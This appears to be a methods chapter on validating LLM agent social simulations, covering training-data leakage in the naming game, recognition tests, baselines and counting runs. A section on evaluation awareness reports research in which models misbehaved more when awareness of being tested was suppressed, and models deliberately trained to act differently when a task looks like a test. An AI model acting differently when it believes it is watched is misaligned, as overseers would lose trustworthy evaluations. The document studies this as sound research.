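Leakage especially threatens claims that a group-level pattern is emergent, meaning that it arose from local interactions without anyone instructing the agents to produce it. If simulated agents settle on a shared norm, it may have arisen from their interactions, or each agent's model may have already learned in training how such experiments end. The most detailed dispute over these two explanations concerns the naming game.

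### The naming game and its language-model version

The naming game is a rule-based model of how a population comes to share a word without a central authority. Each agent keeps a list of names for an object, and the list starts empty. At every step the program picks a speaker and a hearer at random. The speaker utters a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer doesn't have the name, it adds it. If it does, both agents delete every other name from their lists, which is called pruning. Competing names multiply at first and then die out until only one remains. Which one remains is a matter of chance, because the rules treat all names alike.

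In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had LLM agents play the game. In the standard version, the program repeatedly pairs two of 24 copies of a model at random, and each picks one of ten letters from a shuffled list. Both gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt shows an agent its last five interactions, including both players' choices. It describes a 100-round game against "Player 2" and doesn't mention a population or a change of partner. The four models are Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three Llama models with 70 billion parameters, all now several generations old.

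One of the experiment's three main results was that populations of every model converged on a single letter. This held in tests with up to 200 agents and up to 26 names.

The researchers also found collective bias, in which some letters became the convention much more often than others even when agents had no initial preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction the figure was 56.3%, and M became the stronger convention. The agents reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

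The last result was that committed agents could reverse a population's choice. After a population had agreed on one letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other, and everyone switched once there were enough of them. The committed agents had to make up only 2% of the population for Llama 3 but 67%, a majority, for Llama 2. An earlier experiment with people had put the threshold at about 25%. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

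### The objection and the reply

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, pointed out that the simulation's code contains the pruning rule. If agents keep only the last name that matched, later matches on that name become more likely, so it is trivial that the model "picks" it again.

Barrie and Törnberg's main objection was that the models might already know the game. They gave 14 models the game's rules, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any existing model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would converge globally. Most of the models identified a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice, and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted global convergence. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the agents might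 be reproducing material from their training data, and that the simulation's results could not rule this out.

The answers to two of these questions are weak evidence that the model remembers the game. Asking whether a set-up resembles an existing theory invites the model to name one. And a model that had never read about coordination games could easily use the payoffs to work out the best move after a match.

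In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked several models whether the prompt described a game against one player or a whole population. Every answer was "one player", so when GPT-4.1 predicted "global" convergence, it was describing two players settling on a choice rather than a whole population coming to share one.

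They also argued that the models' advice would prevent a population from reaching consensus. If every agent kept using the first name that worked, different pairs would end up using different names.

A more flexible rule doesn't produce consensus either. Suppose each agent repeats its letter after a match and adopts its partner's letter after a mismatch. When a Q player meets an M player, they swap letters, so the number of agents using each letter never changes. In their earliest interactions, the Llama 3.1 agents nearly followed this rule, repeating a successful letter 99.4% of the time and switching after a failure 97.3% of the time. Consensus must therefore have depended on something else, such as how agents used longer histories.

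Finally, the reply cited the minority reversals. Agents following a memorised instruction to keep using the established name would have resisted the newcomers, but these agents switched to the newcomers' name.

### Which results the objection reaches

Convergence is the most open to challenge of the three results. The classic model had already shown that pruning and random pairing lead to consensus, so if pruning also governed the LLM agents, their consensus would reveal little about language models. It is unclear from the exchange whether it did. The original paper describes pruning only for the classic model, and the histories it reports for LLM agents include failures that came after a match. But the reply defends the update rule as a standard part of the game and does not deny that it applied. The saved prompts could settle this by showing whether an agent could still choose from every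 name after a match. Even without pruning, convergence would replicate a result already found in experiments with people.

Neither complaint explains collective bias, because pruning treats all names alike and the classic theory predicts that each name is equally likely to win. But the result should be described more narrowly, since the agents were unbiased only while their memories were empty. The figures of 84.8% and 45.1% describe how a single agent responds to a given history, so individual agents already had the bias, and a researcher could have measured it without running a population. Interaction revealed the bias by producing the histories that the agents responded to.

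Recognition is also a poor explanation for the reversals. A model might have read that committed minorities can overturn conventions, but the prompt did not tell agents that they belonged to a population or that it contained such a minority. Thresholds of 2% and 67% are far from the 25% in the human study. Pruning cannot explain why the threshold varied so much, since the same rule would have applied to every model. A general tendency to match recent partners could explain why agents switched, but this would not require any memory of the experiment.

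Barrie and Törnberg ask what would show that language models organise themselves as human populations do, but Flint Ashery and colleagues say that their agents are not stand-ins for people. If a model recognises the game, that weakens a claim about AI agents less than a claim about people, because deployed agents will have learned from the same literature. Recognition still limits how far the result extends to situations that nobody has written about.

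### Asking the model what it recognises

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026) tested whether six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, could infer the aim of each of 576 simulation studies from its instructions. The models succeeded in 65.2% of cases. The rate was about 95% for bargaining games, 91% for public-goods and common-pool games and 63% for coordination games, but only 25% for open-ended agent societies. In a pilot with older models, the overall rate was 50.8%, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the increase may come from the different selection of studies.

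Evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise the aim of a study act on that knowledge. *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated a simulation of social balance, the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that friendships tend towards patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". The original prompts stated who was friends with whom, and agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. In a redesigned version, agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, and the share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. When the researchers tested the changes separately, the one meant to prevent recognition lowered the share by 26 percentage points. But hiding the relationships also removes information that agents need to balance them, so recognition may not account for the whole drop.

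*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, on five kinds of game. The models also answered separate questions about whether they recognised the experiments, and their answers predicted none of the behaviour that the study compared them with.

A recognition question therefore reveals what a model can retrieve, not what it used during the game. Researchers can get more from the question in several ways:

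- They should ask it in a separate session, so that it doesn't influence play, and include the exact instructions and a sample history.
- An open question, such as "What do you think this is for?", should come before any mention of known theories.
- The same questions about an invented game provide a control. If the model names a famous theory for that game too, its other answers mean less.
- The model should also predict the result in numbers. If it predicts that a minority of 25% will overturn a convention and the simulated threshold is 2%, the agents were not simply acting out the prediction.

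A model that fails to name the experiment may still have learned the behaviour from descriptions of it.

### Changing the game

Researchers can also disguise the game by keeping its payoffs and changing the story, names and labels. Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random six-character strings and rewrote the prompt in two other styles, and biased consensus still appeared. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that such disguises can hide a game's structure. Researchers can check by asking the recognition questions again about the disguised version. If the model no longer recognises the game but still plays it the same way, recall becomes a less likely explanation. If its play changes, the cause is uncertain, because models also respond to wording for reasons unrelated to recognition.

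Altering the payoffs is more informative, because the behaviour reported in published studies can then become a mistake. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about 30. In the altered version, rejecting gives the responder 40 points, so the responder should reject any offer below 40. Offers between 30 and 40 therefore distinguish a responder that follows the human pattern, which would accept them, from one that follows the payoffs, which would reject them.

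The models often followed neither the payoffs nor a memorised script. Only one of the twelve, a small model trained for step-by-step reasoning, set its threshold correctly, rejecting offers from 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepting offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is what a memorised human threshold would produce. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, even 10 points when it could have had 40. This doesn't match published human behaviour either, and looks more like a failure to respond to the payoffs.

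The same study changed the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma so that cooperating always earned more points than defecting. Qwen3-32B then cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, although this could only lower its score. Defecting at the end is a familiar pattern in the ordinary game, where the partner has no later chance to retaliate.

GovSim, the fishing simulation from the previous section, would allow a similar test. If the lake refilled to 100 tons every month whatever the agents caught, and the instructions said so clearly, catching less would no longer protect the stock. Agents that still limited themselves to 10 tons would be following the familiar story of overfishing, or some general preference for moderation, instead of the stated rules. A change in behaviour would show that agents can respond to the new rules, but not that they had worked out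 their behaviour in the original game, because a model can remember a standard answer and still recognise when it no longer applies.

Features of the set-up can also produce behaviour that looks like recall. In Bin Tareaf's naming game, six models agreed on a name as early as the program could detect agreement. In the five with complete records, the agents matched in each of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. All the agents had seen the names in the same order, and the program replaced any unreadable reply with the first name. When each agent had its own shuffled list and the program replaced unreadable replies with random names, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree, up from 50. This was still much faster than in the classic model, where agents took a median of 2,076 interactions. Bin Tareaf attributes the difference to the language models'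 shared preference for certain names. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so list order cannot explain their results.

The most demanding approach is to invent a game. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) proposes searching large public collections of web pages, papers and code for the game's payoffs and names before any model plays it. If researchers searched afterwards, they could blame leakage for any unexpected result. Teo has not yet run the test.

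A model's behaviour in a newly invented game cannot be copied from a published result for that game, but it can still draw on a similar one, because a new story and unusual numbers may conceal an ordinary coordination game. Searching public sources for the game also misses private training data. Because a new game has no earlier human results, researchers would have to collect their own data on how people play it. Barrie and Törnberg add that the game must capture something about human behaviour that is worth studying, which is harder than making up unfamiliar rules.

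### When the model recognises a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested without knowing which experiment it is in. Safety researchers call this evaluation awareness and have found that it can change behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, reported that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and fell when they added it. Hobbhahn also reported that when Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more.

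If the same applies to games, a simulation could make agents look more cooperative than they would be in deployment. These experiments concerned safety tests, not cooperation between agents, so the size of any such effect is unknown. The concern has already affected safety testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being evaluated so often.

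Searching transcripts for such remarks will miss some cases. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. When they suppressed every detectable remark about testing in one model's reasoning, a difference of 7 percentage points in its coding style remained. In a smaller model, the same method left a difference of 65.3 points. Because the researchers created this behaviour deliberately, the experiment shows that awareness can affect behaviour without being mentioned, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

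Looking inside the model is not yet a reliable alternative. Heidari and colleagues tested six open models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In all six, the probes distinguished test questions from ordinary user messages better than chance, although at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it was aware of being tested. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes of this kind mostly respond to the standard format of benchmark questions. Heidari and colleagues compared benchmark questions with real conversations, so format may explain part of their result.

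Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing behaviour directly. They can run the same game once as an openly described experiment with players and points, and once as a realistic work task with the same choices and consequences. If the model behaves differently, that would show that the presentation matters, but not whether the cause was the model's awareness of a test or some other feature of the wording.

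How much this matters depends on what the simulation is meant to predict. Volunteers in a laboratory also know that they are in an experiment, so an agent's awareness of a test does not by itself make it a poor comparison for them. Knowing the hypothesis or the theory can distort human results too. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the theoretical equilibrium in coordination games. But an assistant that handles a customer's purchases normally has no reason to think that it is in an experiment, so a prompt that begins with "Player 1" and a table of points is a more serious mismatch for claims about deployed agents.

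## Choosing baselines that could produce the same result

Agents that choose at random or follow a one-line rule may produce the same result as language-model agents, even when that result is new to the literature and absent from the model's training data. Researchers test for this by running a baseline, which is a simpler agent, rule or condition in the same setting. Different baselines rule out different explanations, so the right choice depends on the claim.

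| Baseline, roughly from cheapest to most expensive | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| Random choice | The agents' decisions matter to the outcome |
| Fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat | The agents do more than react to the last move |
| Perfect play | The group falls short of what was possible |
| Equilibrium prediction | The agents act as self-interested players would in theory |
| Hand-written rules in the same environment | Using a language model changes the outcome |
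| Trained reinforcement-learning agents | Language models do something that trial and error does not achieve |
| One model alone with the same number of calls | Interaction helps, beyond the extra computation |
| People | The agents behave as people do |

The first four baselines need little more than a short program or some algebra. Running a single model with the same number of calls takes about as much compute as the simulation.

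### Random choice, fixed strategies and equilibrium

Random agents sometimes outperform trained ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used *SOCIOVERSE2*, a social simulation platform, to model China's bulk purchasing of drugs. On a measure of how well hospitals fared, random choice scored 0.629, while an earlier method that trained only the drug companies scored 0.382. The new method, which also trained the government and the hospitals, scored 0.859. Without the random baseline, its advantage would have looked about twice as large.

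Researchers can use fixed strategies as baselines to test claims about reciprocity or forgiveness, and can often work out the results on paper. In the 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, where the program flips one action in ten, two tit-for-tat players would copy each other's flipped actions. Each round of copying adds another chance of a flip, so the probability that a player intends to cooperate in round t is (1 + 0.8^(t−1))/2. This is 100% in the first round and 90% in the second, then approaches 50%, with an average of 58% over the 30 rounds. If two LLM agents cooperated at about that rate, copying would be enough to explain it.

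Equilibrium predictions require a game that theorists can solve. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post offers and trade as soon as a bid meets an asking price. Each of the 11 buyers had a private maximum price and each of the 11 sellers had a private minimum, both spaced evenly from $0.75 to $3.25. Supply and demand balance at a price of $2.00, with six trades per round.

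The design follows an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962, so the study also has a human baseline. By the fifth round, prices in Smith's market typically differed from $2.00 by about 7 cents. The difference was about 23 cents for GPT-5.4 Mini, 31 for GPT-5.4 and 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The GPT-5.4 traders realised only 36% to 67% of the possible gains from trade, depending on the round. They often changed their offers one cent at a time, and each round ended after 300 turns whether or not they had reached a deal.

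The number of trades is an imperfect measure of efficiency here, because the sixth trade in equilibrium is between a buyer and a seller whose limits are both $2.00 and adds nothing to the total gains. A market with five trades can therefore be fully efficient.

Random traders are an especially useful baseline for this kind of market. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed that programs making random offers achieved nearly all the possible gains in double auctions, as long as they could not trade at a loss. High efficiency is therefore poor evidence of intelligent trading. Even the highest efficiency in the study by Struski and colleagues, 91% for GPT-5.4 Mini in the last round, would not be impressive by comparison.

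### Replacing only the decision rule

The most direct way to test what a language model adds is to replace only the step in a rule-based simulation where an agent decides. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Agent-Based Urban Mobility Simulations* (2026) does this. In its rule-based version, drivers look for a new route when a score based on congestion, travel time and similar factors exceeds 0.5. In the other version, a language model decides when to look. The same routing algorithm finds the route in both versions.

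Zhang and colleagues made this kind of replacement in ten classic models, including Schelling's segregation model and Sugarscape, in which agents gather sugar on a grid and wealth becomes unequal. Agents using the original rules and agents using three older language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) received the same observations and chose from the same actions. The researchers averaged the outcomes of ten rule-based runs, then scored every run from 0 to 1 by how close it came to that average. Rule-based runs scored 0.911 on average, rather than 1, because chance makes runs differ. The language models scored between 0.885 and 0.900.

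The match was closest in Schelling's model and poorest in Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, where fixed strategies give almost the same result every time and any departure from them lowers the score. The language models also had trouble with a model of flocking, which requires agents to choose exact headings.

Some of the agreement is built into the scores. For Schelling's model, the score combines the number of residents satisfied before anyone moves with the number satisfied at the end. The first number does not depend on anyone's decisions, and neither measures segregation. The score for a spreading rumour includes the size of the population, which the agents cannot affect. Sugarscape has a more informative score, based on average wealth, the number of survivors and inequality.

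In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues compared how quickly Schelling's residents settled when a language model or the rule made their decisions. When the model received the same neighbourhood statistics as the rule, everyone was satisfied by step 12, about as quickly as with the rule. When it received a description of the neighbourhood in words and a persona that considered moving costs and patience, everyone was satisfied by step 18. The final pattern was the same, so a researcher interested only in that pattern could use the rule and save the cost of running the model.

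*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* made a narrower change to Schelling's model. Only one of about 320 households used a language model, and only to judge which neighbours were similar to that household. Each neighbour described itself with the sentence "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", and the model had to match these sentences to the household's preference for blue or red. The two smallest of four Qwen3.5 models failed preliminary checks of this task, so the researchers used the 4-billion-parameter version.

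The researchers found no significant difference in the share of satisfied households at any of 60 steps. This was a weak test because one household can directly change that share by only about 0.3 percentage points, and the researchers allowed confidence intervals up to 10 points wide. The running times differed much more clearly, with twenty rule-based runs taking about 2 seconds and twenty runs with the language model taking 8,917 seconds. If all 320 households used the model one after another at that speed, the twenty runs would take about 33 days.

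Comparisons with rule-based baselines are more demanding when there are real data to match. Zhang and colleagues simulated residential segregation in Chicago with 19,235 agents, each representing many residents. They measured segregation with the dissimilarity index, the share of one group that would have to move for two groups to be evenly spread. Starting from the 2010 census, they moved 15% of households at random, which lowered the Black–White index from 0.835 to about 0.72. They then let the agents relocate for 15 steps to see whether the index would return to its original level.

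| How households decide | Black–White index after 15 steps |
|---|---|
| Random reassignment | about 0.05 |
| Schelling's rule, random destination | 0.743 |
| Language model (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.782 |
| Schelling's rule, best available destination | 0.788 |
| Separate thresholds for each racial group | 0.875 |
| Weighted score for each neighbourhood | 0.839 |
| *2010 census* | *0.835* |

On this index, the weighted score came much closer to the census than the language model did, and a version of Schelling's rule did about as well as the model. The evidence for the language model comes from other outcomes. Its final Asian–White index almost matched the census (0.435 against 0.434), while both of the more elaborate rules produced values that were too high. Its households also moved less over time, from about 1,050 moves in the first step to 250 in the last, whereas the rule-based households kept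 moving as often as the simulation allowed.

However, the language-model households may have stopped partly because of hand-written filters in their decision procedure, which limited the share of a household's own race at its destination. The researchers gave the rules the same limits on moves and arrivals but do not list these filters among the shared constraints. In a test on part of the city, removing the constraints on movement made the language-model households overshoot the census too. Running every rule with the same filters would show how much of the advantage came from the language model. Each run of the full city also needed about 275,000 model calls.

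Replacing a rule with a language model can change the outcome substantially. In a simulated market for radio spectrum, *BLAST* (2026) recorded 84 transactions by LLM traders in first-price auctions and 25 by traders that followed formulas. The choice of agent therefore matters in that market, but this comparison does not show which kind trades more like people.

### Perfect play and the reasons for failure

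An agent that fails to cooperate in a social dilemma may be selfish or just bad at the game. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) separates these explanations by removing the conflict of interest. Ten copies of a model worked together for 20 rounds. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task needed four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. A public directory listed who held each piece. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept a copy. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue.

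The perfect-play baseline is a program that requests everything it lacks, answers every request truthfully and submits each task as soon as it can. Since a task takes two rounds, ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. The program finished 204. The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, finished between 5.8% and 78.9% as many.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues had a program handle one half of the exchange at a time. When the program made all the requests, the agents still had to decide whether to answer, so a low score suggested that they were unwilling to. When the program answered all the requests, a low score suggested that the agents couldn't ask for the right pieces or submit finished tasks.

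| Share of perfect play | Normal | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but did poorly at the rest of the work. o3 did almost everything right once it no longer depended on other copies of itself to reply. In normal play, those copies truthfully answered only 60% of requests. A small payment for each piece of information sent nearly tripled the number of tasks completed. These results are good evidence that o3's main problem was withholding information.

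The evidence on o3-mini is less consistent. It answered 95% of requests in normal play, yet automating the requests cut its score from 50.4% to 17.2%. Unwillingness to share would not explain why the group did worse with more requests. The automatic requests arrived every round, and their number may have changed how the agents behaved, since automating one side of an exchange can change the other side too.

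"Unwilling" may also be too strong a word for some models. GPT-5-mini looked unwilling in the same test, but its output doubled when the instructions explicitly told agents to send whatever others requested. This change improved output more than the payment did (99% against 75%). The original instruction to cooperate may not have made it clear enough that agents should answer every request.

The baseline of 204 tasks is the score of a sensible fixed policy, not the best possible score. The published rules allow agents to send information before anyone asks for it. If they all sent everything they had to everyone in the first round, each could finish two tasks in every later round, for a total of at least 380. Percentages of the baseline therefore understate how much better a group could do. This does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of failure.

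### Trained agents and a human reference

A score given as a share of the maximum is hard to interpret when nobody comes close to the maximum. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduced alem, a survival game in which teams of three explore, craft, trade and fight. The benchmark separates basic tasks from those that require agents to act at the same moment or to finish what another agent has started. Thirteen language models averaged about 6% of the maximum reward, but the reference scores on the hardest setting were also far below the maximum.

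| Share of maximum reward, hardest setting | Basic tasks | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| Trained agents, 100 million steps | 12.2% | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained agents, 1 billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Scripted policy with full information | 7.3% | 17.0% | 11.4% |
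| Three people, one session | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

GPT-5.4 did well on basic tasks but coordinated worse than the average model, so a general inability to play does not explain its low total. Another useful baseline is the same agents with one ability removed, which shows what that ability contributes. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well at both basic tasks and coordination, but when the researchers stopped its agents from communicating, its coordination score fell to 5.3% while its score on basic tasks fell only to 11.6%.

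How a language model compares with reinforcement learning can depend on how long the reinforcement-learning agents were trained. Gemini coordinated about three times as well as agents trained for 100 million steps, but no better than agents trained for a billion. A paper that reported only the shorter training would have made the language model look far superior. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) also found that timing mattered. Early in the simulation, LLM bidders did better than simple learners that had to find good prices by trial and error. This advantage corresponded to about 40 days of trading, so a comparison made after the learners had caught up could have a different result.

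The scripted policy and the human team also have limits as baselines. On the easiest setting the script scored 31.1%, more than the human team's 26.6%, but on the hardest it scored lower than Gemini even though it could see the whole game. The three people on the team had helped create the benchmark, so they knew it unusually well. But their session on the hardest setting covered only 455 of a possible 10,000 steps, and they might have scored more with longer play. These results show that better play is possible, but not how well people usually do.

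### One model with the same budget

Five agents that talk for three rounds make about 15 model calls. Comparing them with a single call confuses the effect of talking with the effect of extra computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies of multi-agent systems that answer questions or solve problems. In 123 comparisons the group beat a single answer, but in 53 of these it lost its advantage when the single model could also produce several answers and vote on them.

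In one set of results, a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate between five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a majority vote over the answers the five agents gave before debating was correct 74.7% of the time. The gain came from having five attempts, and debating reduced it. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and likewise found that debate beat a single agent but not a vote over nine independent answers.

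A group and a solo baseline can rarely be given exactly equal resources, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a practical rule. A gain can be credited to communication only if the group beats a solo baseline that used at least as many resources. A solo baseline that did as well with no more resources is enough to rule out a gain. The result also depends on what each agent knows. If all agents receive the same prompt, their messages cannot add any information about the answer, but agents who hold different evidence can benefit from sharing it.

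A simulated society has no correct answer to vote on, so the equivalent baseline is a single model that writes every participant's part. If that model produces the same pattern, the pattern is not evidence that separate agents had to interact to produce it.

### Rules fitted after the result

One objection to rule-based baselines is that researchers can make a simple rule match any result by adjusting it afterwards. Suppose two LLM agents cooperate 58% of the time in the noisy Prisoner's Dilemma described above. Tit-for-tat produces the same rate, but so does cooperating at random with a probability of 58%. At least one of these rules must be a poor description of how the agents choose, and the match does not show which.

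Testing under new conditions can distinguish tit-for-tat from the coin. Without accidental flips, two tit-for-tat players always cooperate, while the coin still produces 58% cooperation. Researchers should therefore choose the rules and their settings before running the LLM agents, then compare predictions under conditions they did not use to adjust the rules or settings. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi similarly asks researchers to declare which computing resources they will match before they look at the outcomes.

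A very simple rule also leaves researchers less room for fitting. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM agents with such rules in a game where players build industry and armies while using up a shared environment. Each rule-based player has fixed preferences about production and attack. If the LLM agents behave much like these players, there is little reason to attribute the result to more elaborate reasoning. A difference is less informative, because better-chosen rules might still have matched the LLM agents' behaviour.

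Zhang and colleagues come closer to a full test in their simulations of opinion on Twitter during three social movements. They fitted five rule-based models to about one week of data and tested them on another week. Replacing the 300 most influential of 1,000 users with LLM agents improved the correlation with the real course of opinion in all 15 comparisons. For the MeToo movement, the best correlation rose from 0.483 with rules alone to 0.724.

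But no single combination was best for all three movements, and the highest correlations come from choosing a combination for each movement after seeing the results. The combination that did best for MeToo reached only 0.427 for *Roe v. Wade*, where the best rule alone reached 0.733. The LLM agents could also read news reports introduced during the simulation, which rules that only update a numerical attitude cannot do. Comparing them with a rule that shifts attitudes by a preset amount after each report would test whether the advantage came from the language model's reasoning or from the news.

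If a rule chosen in advance keeps matching the simulation's results under new conditions, a researcher studying people has little reason to use language models, because the rule costs less to run and anyone can inspect it. For a researcher studying AI agents, the match is a useful finding, because the rule briefly describes how those agents behave and can predict, with little computation, what larger groups of them would do.

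## Counting runs correctly and checking the measurements

To decide whether LLM agents differ from a baseline by more than chance, researchers need to know how many independent observations they have. A simulation with 500 agents usually has far fewer than 500, because agents that talk to each other influence each other. Suppose 50 agents discuss a proposed tax and 48 end up supporting it. If the others followed one agent who made a persuasive argument early on, the 48 votes are closer to one observation than to 48 independent ones. In a second run, an early objection could turn most of the agents against the tax.

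### The run as the unit of analysis

*Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that researchers can independently assign to a treatment. In a study of communication, researchers allow or forbid messages for a whole group of agents, so the unit is one run of the simulation. Each agent only provides a measurement of its run. Counting these measurements as units is a mistake called pseudoreplication. It makes the sample look larger than it is and produces too many false positives.

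The mistake is common in other fields too. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed experiments that treated parent animals and measured their offspring. Only 22% of the studies replicated the right unit. Another 46% contained pseudoreplication, and the rest gave too little information to tell.

How much the mistake matters depends on how alike the agents within a run are. The usual measure is the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is the share of all variation in an outcome that comes from differences between runs. If ρ is 0, agents in the same run are no more alike than agents in different runs. If ρ is 1, all the agents in a run give the same result. With n agents in total and m agents in each run, the effective sample size is

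n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 10 runs of 50 agents with ρ = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 500 agents are equivalent to about 32 independent observations. Error bars calculated from 500 observations would be too narrow by a factor of about four (the square root of 15.7).

Adding agents to each run hardly increases the effective sample size. With 100 agents per run, it rises only from 31.8 to 32.6, and with ten runs it cannot exceed 10/0.3, or about 33. Doubling the number of runs instead raises it to 64. Even a very small correlation matters in a large simulation. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives the example of groups of 1,000 with ρ = 0.01, where the true standard errors are 3.3 times those calculated by ignoring the grouping.

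Researchers can rarely estimate ρ well from a few runs. It is simpler to reduce each run to one number, such as its average cooperation rate, and compare those numbers, which requires no estimate of ρ. Having many agents still helps, because it makes each run's average more precise.

### Why agents in a run resemble each other

Copies of one model already resemble each other before they interact, so a study needs a control condition to measure how much similarity interaction adds. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) gave 25 agents different starting opinions on a political question and had them discuss it for ten rounds. They used three small open models, four questions and three patterns of who could read whom. In the control runs, the same agents saw only their own earlier replies.

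The variance of the agents' opinions fell by 44% on average even when they were alone. In groups it fell by 70% to 86%, depending on the network. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still held an opinion ended on the same side. Each of those runs counts as one observation of which side won, not 25.

The 108 runs are not fully independent of each other either. There were only three random seeds, and for each combination of model, question and seed, all three networks started from the same first round of text. Fadel and colleagues therefore describe their tests as evidence of consistency across the conditions they ran, not of generalisation beyond them.

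Interaction has a similar effect on tasks with correct answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, applied the formula above to teams of up to 30 copies of a model. On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 agents had an effective team size, measured by how varied their answers were, of about 6 when each reconsidered its own answer and about 1.8 when they read each other's answers. On hard multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed so closely from the start (a correlation of about 0.97) that interaction could hardly reduce their independence further.

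A thousand runs of one model can give a precise estimate of how that model behaves. They count as only one observation of how language models in general behave, because adding runs does not remove the similarity that comes from sharing a model.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A single run does not show how much the results vary by chance. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier simulations for relying on one run, and repeats its simulation of an online forum 30 times with different random seeds. Three runs per condition is a common compromise. Curvo and colleagues used three per model when they reproduced GovSim, and *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) uses three by default, each lasting 200 rounds. Longer runs do not make up for a small number of runs, because later rounds in a run depend on earlier ones.

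Three runs per condition can establish little, as an exact permutation test shows. Suppose researchers run a simulation three times with messages and three times without. If messages made no difference, any three of the six results could equally have come from the runs with messages, and there are 20 ways to choose those three. The test calculates the difference between the conditions for each of the 20 choices, and the p-value is the share that give a difference at least as large as the one observed. The actual grouping is one of the 20, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.05.

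With three runs in each condition, the clearest possible result is that all three runs in one condition score higher than all three in the other. Six runs can be divided between the two conditions in 20 ways. A two-sided test counts two of these, the observed result and the equally large difference in the opposite direction, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

| Runs in each condition | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest two-sided p-value |
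|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

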